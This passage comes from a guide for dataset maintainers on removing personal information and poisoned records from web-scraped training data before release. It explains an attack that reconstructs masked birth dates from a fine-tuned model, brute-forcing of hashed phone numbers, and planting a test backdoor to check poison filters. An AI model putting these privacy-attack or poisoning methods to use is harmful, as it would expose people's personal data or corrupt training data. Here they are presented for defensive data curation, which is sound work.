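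A hash list covers only images that somebody has already found and confirmed, so it misses new photographs, newly generated images and copies altered enough to change the hash. LAION's partners supplied their lists in July 2024, so a maintainer who reuses Re-LAION-5B today should ask those partners for a new check.

Hash lists of illegal images also miss lawful pictures that compromise a child's privacy. Fortune (2024) reported that Human Rights Watch found at least 170 links in LAION-5B to photos and personal details of children in Brazil, many of them from personal blogs and social media. Finding ordinary family photographs like these requires face detection, caption searches or a complaint from the family.

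Maintainers should leave it to authorised organisations to confirm suspected abuse images. Their analysts can lawfully view the material and can ask the website to remove it, whereas deleting a link from a dataset leaves the image online. Publishing the addresses of suspected images would help other people find them, so maintainers should share lists only in hashed form and with approved partners.

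### Is partial cleaning worthwhile?

Hong and colleagues argue that no automated cleaning can remove all personal information from web-scraped data. Their face results support this, since a reasonably good detector still left around 100 million images unblurred. The cards and résumés are weaker evidence because CommonPool's maintainers had not tried to remove identifiers from text or documents, so these finds don't show how well such cleaning works.

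Blurring has other weaknesses. Users can turn it off, and the published face boxes make it easier to extract the faces. The person may still be recognisable from the caption. Among 139 images that showed a face and came with the person's full name and a reference to their religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation, 20 had no box, and blurring the other 119 would have left the names in place. Partial cleaning can give maintainers false confidence that a dataset is anonymous. European law still applies to whatever personal data remains.

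Still, "all" is a very demanding standard. SCRFD found a face in about 25,000 of the 100,000 test images. If about three quarters of those detections were correct, it missed every face in only about 4% of the images with real faces. Blurring offers some protection to the people in the other 96% and barely harms the models.

A maintainer could do better by blurring every face that either SCRFD or Rekognition finds. Among the images where SCRFD found nothing, this would have covered the 854 with real people and needlessly blurred parts of 591 others, a precision of 59%. Because a false positive only blurs part of a picture, a maintainer can use a much lower threshold for blurring than for deleting records.

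Exif tags are even simpler to deal with. The audit found location tags on 102,000 images, and a check of 5,000 of these suggested that 28.6% gave precise coordinates, which would be about 29 million images in the full dataset. CommonPool's download software extracts Exif tags and saves them with each image. Deleting them all would remove the location data from every downloaded copy without relying on a detector that can make mistakes.

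The audit is therefore strong evidence against calling a cleaned dataset anonymous, but it gives little reason not to clean one. It recommends testing cleaning methods before release and, preferably, using datasets whose contributors have agreed to take part. *Large image datasets* (2020) proposed blurring faces and giving researchers a way to report any that were missed. People can ask for their own images to be removed from CommonPool, but they first have to discover that they are in it.

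## What to do with flagged records before release

A maintainer has to decide what happens to each record that a detector flags. Deleting it is often the wrong choice, because a page with one phone number on it may otherwise be harmless and useful. The main options are:

| Choice | For poisoned records | For personal information |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the record | The usual choice | Best for records that contain little else, such as lists of voters |
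| Mask the span (replace it with a marker) | Useful mainly for a planted comment on an honest page | Best for ordinary pages with a few identifiers |
| Substitute an invented value | Not useful | Good where a marker would spoil the text |
| Hold for review | Good for groups that may be legitimate | Good for uncertain flags |
| Restrict access | Good for sharing examples with researchers who study attacks | Good for valuable text that masking cannot make safe, such as medical interviews |
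| Withhold the dataset | Necessary if someone has tampered with a source and nobody can tell how much | Necessary if most records are sensitive |

### Deletion, masking and substitution

Deletion works well for poisoned records because the maintainer rarely knows which part of a record does the harm. In the experiment with film reviews, removing the unusual signature would still have left hundreds of positive reviews labelled "negative". A comment planted on a blog post is an exception, because the maintainer can remove it and keep the post.

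Masking suits personal information because a false positive removes a few characters instead of a whole page, but it can still damage a record. *WordInferBench* (2026) describes a test for software agents that edit Word documents. Its developers deleted every document that contained a photograph of a face and replaced eight categories of personal information in the others with placeholders. They then checked that the object the agent had to edit was unchanged, and dropped the record if it wasn't. The maintainer of a code dataset could similarly check that masked files still have valid syntax.

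A person can remain recognisable after masking. If a post reads "I'm Maria Jensen, the only vet on the island", followed by a phone number, the words "the only vet on the island" could still identify her after her name and number are masked. Masking one kind of identifier can also leave another beside it. For example, a record in Hugging Face's web dataset FineWeb had a placeholder email address next to two phone numbers (Hugging Face, 2024). If a dataset gives the web address of each record, readers can often look up the unmasked original.

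A masked record can help an attacker recover what was masked. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, studied attacks on models fine-tuned on private conversations. In one setting, the attacker has a masked copy of the target's record and uses it as a prompt. For each possible birth date, the attacker compares the probability the model assigns to it after the masked record with the probability after a neutral phrase such as "The date of birth is". A large difference suggests that the model learned the date from the original record. The attack needs a model trained on the unmasked data, so a maintainer should mask the data before anyone trains on it.

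Bhattacharjee and colleagues prefer invented values to markers, because a marker in place of a name disrupts the text and lowers the quality of questions and answers a model writes from it. Their tool gives a person the same false name throughout a record and a different one in each new record. If the false name stayed the same across records, a reader could collect all the records about one patient and perhaps identify the patient.

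A randomly generated replacement phone number may belong to someone, so it is safer to use values reserved for examples, such as email addresses at example.com. Reviewers also can't tell an invented name from a real one that the detector missed, which makes missed names harder for attackers to spot but also harder for the maintainer to count.

### What large open datasets do now

Maintainers of large open datasets treat the same identifiers differently. *Dolma* (2024) describes an earlier Ai2 dataset whose pipeline counts the email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses on each page. If a page has one to five, the pipeline replaces them with markers and keeps the rest of the text. It deletes pages with six or more, because they are more likely to expose other personal information. The pipeline replaced identifiers on 0.02% of web pages and deleted 0.001% of pages.

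The main account of Dolma 3's web pipeline lists no step for personal information. Ettinger and colleagues took more care with PDFs. They found that a filter has to account for the type of document, since a conference paper and a bank statement may both give someone's name and employer, but only the paper is meant for the public. One language model checks the first page for identity numbers, login details and sensitive facts tied to a person. A smaller one identifies the type of document from its first 5,000 characters, and rules then determine which documents to delete. Both models could miss a passport number on page 30 because they read only the start of each document.

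Penedo and colleagues replaced email addresses and public IP addresses in the released version of FineWeb. Hugging Face replaced the same two kinds of data in FineWeb2, the multilingual successor, but did not mask phone numbers because the patterns for detecting them produced too many false positives.

The code dataset *The Stack v3* comes in two editions. According to Hugging Face, the full edition contains files exactly as they were on GitHub, including any passwords and keys. The training edition masks five categories of sensitive data, but Hugging Face warns that detection is imperfect.

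Two European collections also differ in how they replace identifiers. *The German Commons* (2025), which contains openly licensed German text, uses generic replacements and publishes a list of them so that users can find and change them. *Common Corpus* (2025), which is multilingual, uses realistic invented values, on the grounds that generic ones could make a model worse at handling real identifiers.

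| Dataset | Categories | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| *Dolma* | Email, phone, IP address | Markers for up to five, deletion for six or more |
| Dolma 3 PDFs | Identity numbers, login details, sensitive facts about a person | Deletion by document type, 4.9% of documents |
| FineWeb and FineWeb2 | Email, public IP address | Substitution |
| The Stack v3, training edition | Email, key, name, password, IP address | Markers, with invented private IP addresses |
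| *The German Commons* | Email, phone, IP address, card, IBAN, web address | Generic replacements |
| *Common Corpus* | Email, phone, IP address, IBAN, web address | Realistic invented values |

Only the code dataset masks names in running text, so names in the web datasets usually remain. Leaving every phone number in place also seems too cautious for ordinary web pages, where masking a product code by mistake does little harm. In code and mathematics, the same mistake could change a program or an equation. In *Common Corpus*, Presidio's standard settings found phone numbers in 55–60% of the texts that had them, and extra patterns raised this to 85%.

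### A release procedure for 100 million documents

The following example combines the checks for a dataset of 100 million web pages. The counts, rates, times and prices are assumptions, except those with a cited source.

| Stage | Pages examined | Result | Computing | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record sources and hashes | 100 million | Address, date and hash for each page | 10 processor hours | 0 |
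| Count and remove duplicates | 100 million | 60 million pages left | 200 processor hours | 0 |
| Run patterns and word counts | 60 million | 2 million flags for personal information, 600,000 for poison | 100 processor hours | 0 |
| Run a personal-information detector | 2 million | 586,000 pages confirmed | 9 GPU hours | 0 |
| Run an LLM judge | 600,000 | 6,000 pages for people to read | 57 GPU hours | 100 |
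| Review random samples | 4,000 | Estimates of errors | 0 | 67 |
| Train a trial model | 60 million | 200 unusual groups | 850 GPU hours | 67 |

Before changing anything, the maintainer should save each page's URL, crawl date and SHA-256 hash. Masking changes the hash, so the maintainer should publish the new hash and keep the original private. If the original hash were public, an attacker could recover a masked phone number by trying every possible number in the page until the hashes matched. There are only ten billion ten-digit numbers, so this might take minutes on one GPU.

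Suppose 600,000 of the remaining pages (1%) contain personal information, a much higher rate than *Dolma* reported. The patterns flag 540,000 of these pages and 1.46 million harmless ones. The detector then confirms 95% of the flagged pages that contain personal information and 5% of the harmless ones, which gives 513,000 correct flags and 73,000 wrong ones. If 5% of the confirmed pages have six or more identifiers, the maintainer deletes those pages, about 29,000, and masks the identifiers in the other 557,000.

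The detector examines only pages that the patterns flagged, so it can't find what they missed. At the speed of Hsu and Berlin's detector, running it on all 60 million pages would take about 280 GPU hours, which is affordable for a dataset of this size.

A model with about seven billion parameters could read the 600,000 pages flagged as possible poison for about $114. This estimate is based on *olmOCR* (2025), which reports that a model of that size could convert a million PDF pages to text for less than $190. People then read the 6,000 pages the model selects, which takes 100 hours at a minute each. Suppose 180 of those pages carry almost the same comment praising a fertiliser. The maintainer searches the whole dataset for its wording, finds 40 more copies that the filters missed, and removes the comment from all 220 pages. A team without 100 hours to spare could instead delete all 6,000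 pages, which are only 0.01% of the dataset.

Reviewers read 1,000 of the confirmed pages to measure precision, which should be about 87.5%. They also read 3,000 of the other 59.4 million pages. If four of those contain personal information, an estimated 79,000 pages were missed, with a plausible range of about 20,000 to 200,000.

The maintainer plants a known backdoor in a trial copy of the masked pages, then trains a small model on that copy. At 1,500 tokens a page, the dataset has 90 billion tokens. Based on an estimate scaled down from the cost of Olmo 3, training a model with one billion parameters would cost about $1,300, and saving an embedding for every page might add a third. Reviewers then read 20 pages from each of 200 unusual groups.

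The maintainer should set the conditions for release before seeing any results. One condition could be that the trial reveals the planted backdoor. If all four missed pages came from forums, the maintainer could release the rest of the dataset and hold back the forum pages until a better filter is available.

The reviewers spend 234 hours in total, about six weeks for one person. At $30 an hour, this costs almost four times as much as the GPU time at $2 an hour, so another cheap automatic check is worth adding if it saves even a day of reading.

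### Why duplicates need counting first

If the same text appears on 5,000 unrelated sites, duplicate removal leaves one copy that looks like any other page. Recording the number of copies gives reviewers a reason to look at the remaining copy. The maintainer should also count repeated sentences to catch comments planted on many different pages. In a test by Graf and colleagues, adding a filter for duplicate documents did not affect how often planted comments survived.

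Ettinger and colleagues note that widely copied pages tend to be slightly better, although their pipeline discards the copy counts. Hugging Face saves these counts for FineWeb2, and *FineWeb2* (2025) describes using them to decide which pages to repeat in training. In nine Arabic-language tests, this raised six scores, lowered two and left one unchanged. But spam is also widely copied, so a maintainer should screen the most copied pages before repeating any.

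The list of copies is useful again when someone asks the maintainer to remove a page. The training edition of The Stack v3 keeps one file from each group of near-duplicates, preferring the repository with the most stars. If the maintainer deletes only the kept file and reruns the selection, another copy could take its place.

### Side effects of filtering

A filter that removes a small share of a dataset can still remove a large share of the text in a language with few pages. If a filter deletes 600,000 of 60 million pages, the dataset loses 1%. But if 40,000 of the deleted pages are in a language that has only 100,000, that language loses 40% of its pages. Maintainers should check removal rates by language and source before deleting anything, and set separate thresholds where the rates differ widely.

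Flags can also cast suspicion on contributors. Hugging Face's *Exact copy of this dataset on HuggingFace* records a complaint from someone who uploaded a version of FineWeb with the duplicate rows removed, only for the site to mark 218 of the files as unsafe. According to the reply, these were false positives, and the company had exempted its own copy from the scanner but could not do the same for outside users. A fairer system would label flags as unconfirmed and give every contributor the same way to appeal.

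Publishing a filter lets other people check it for errors and bias, but Graf and colleagues assume that attackers will also run it on their own text. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and its measured error rates but keep some of the test phrases and exact thresholds private. Independent auditors could still examine the withheld details. Secrecy offers limited protection, since an attacker can often guess how a filter works.

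A public list of flags can lead people to the private data. For example, the two editions of The Stack v3 both identify files by repository and path, so anyone who finds a marker in the training edition can look for the same file in the full one and may be able to read what the marker replaced. A maintainer should publish only totals and restrict access to the log of individual records. Replacing phone numbers in the log with ordinary hashes isn't enough, since an attacker can hash every possible number and compare.

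### When removing one address exposes another

Removing some personal information can change which of the remaining identifiers a model repeats. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, inserted email addresses into Wikipedia text, each only once, and fine-tuned the language model GPT-2-XL on the result. They gave the model 25,000 short prompts, deleted every address it reproduced from the training data, and fine-tuned the original model again on what was left. The new model reproduced addresses that the first one had not. The same prompts stopped producing addresses after four rounds.

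Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. To rule out chance, the team trained five more models on the unchanged data, and these revealed fewer new addresses than the models trained after deletions. The newly exposed addresses were already fairly predictable to the first model, so they were probably close to being memorized from the start.

*The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) describes the same pattern in image classifiers. Removing the images most vulnerable to a privacy attack should have improved overall privacy by a factor of 15, but improved it only by a factor of two.

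Despite these results, masking a whole category of identifier before training should work much better than waiting to see which addresses leak. Borkar and colleagues also varied how many email addresses the training data contained. With one method of generating text, a model trained on all the addresses reproduced 283 of them, while a model trained on half reproduced 57. The model trained on half was also usually less likely to reproduce the addresses that both datasets contained. The experiments covered only email addresses, so other identifiers may behave differently.

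### Legal duties and official guidance

Publishing personal data counts as processing under the EU's data protection regulation, so a maintainer covered by the regulation needs a legal basis. For scraped text, this is usually a legitimate interest that the rights of the people in the data do not override. The maintainer must keep no more personal data than the purpose requires and must inform the people concerned. If contacting them individually would take disproportionate effort, the maintainer can publish a public notice instead.

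The AI Act makes model developers, not dataset maintainers, responsible for summarizing training data. According to datos.gob.es (2025), a Spanish government site, general-purpose models have needed a summary since 2 August 2025, though developers have until 2 August 2027 to provide one for models that were already on the market. The European Commission calls its template for these summaries a "common minimal baseline". Maintainers can help developers by publishing the dataset's sources, dates, size and languages.

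Official security guidance is voluntary for most maintainers. Under the joint agencies' advice on signing datasets, a masked version is a revision, so it needs its own signature and a changelog entry.

### Removal after release

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* describes someone who found their medical records in LAION-5B and asked to have them removed. One of the dataset's creators replied that the hosting website was responsible, because LAION did not host the images. But removing the link from the dataset would have kept the image out of later downloads.

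A maintainer who accepts a removal request should find and remove every copy of the record in the current version and withdraw older versions. The maintainer also needs a private list of removed records, or the next crawl may bring them back. The EU regulation normally gives the maintainer a month to respond. It also requires a maintainer who must erase published data to take reasonable steps to tell others who are processing it.

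Removals can take years to reach a new version. BigCode's page for an earlier code dataset, *The Stack*, shows that version 1.2 excluded code from people who had opted out by 9 February 2023. Version 1.3 covers requests made before 29 July 2026, almost three and a half years later. BigCode's version history for *The Stack dedup*, an edition without near-duplicates, ends at 1.2, so later requests may not have reached it. Hugging Face says it applies requests to The Stack v3 before each patch release.

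A new version of a dataset cannot change copies that people already have. DataComp's datasets, including CommonPool, had 2.2 million downloads by the time of the audit. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a language model trained partly on FineWeb2 and notes that names and phone numbers may remain in that data. Filling in FineWeb2's removal form now cannot change what the model has already learned. The Turing Way, a handbook on data science, describes removing specific information from a trained model as an unsolved technical problem.

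### What the documentation should report

*The Moltbook Files* (2026), which describes a dataset of posts and comments from the site Moltbook, gives unusually clear figures on masking and filtering. The team searched 2,663,967 pieces of text, found personal information or credentials in 12,435 of them, and masked 13,373 items. These included 7,203 cryptocurrency addresses, 3,240 phone numbers and 541 US Social Security numbers. The paper also reports how many records each of the other filters removed.

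Such counts should come with a precision estimate. The team used Presidio to find the Social Security numbers, and in the audit of C4, none of the 200 Presidio matches that people checked was real. Many of the 541 flagged numbers may therefore be harmless.

For the example of 100 million pages, the documentation could say that the maintainer masked 557,000 pages and deleted 29,000 for personal information, that 87.5% of a checked sample had been correctly flagged, and that between 20,000 and 200,000 affected pages probably remain. It should name the detectors and their versions, define each category, and break down the removal rates by language and source. For poison, it should list the kinds of attack the maintainer planted as tests and the share each filter caught. It also needs a contact for removal requests and a dated version history, so that a developer can tell whether an older copy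 still contains records the maintainer has since removed.
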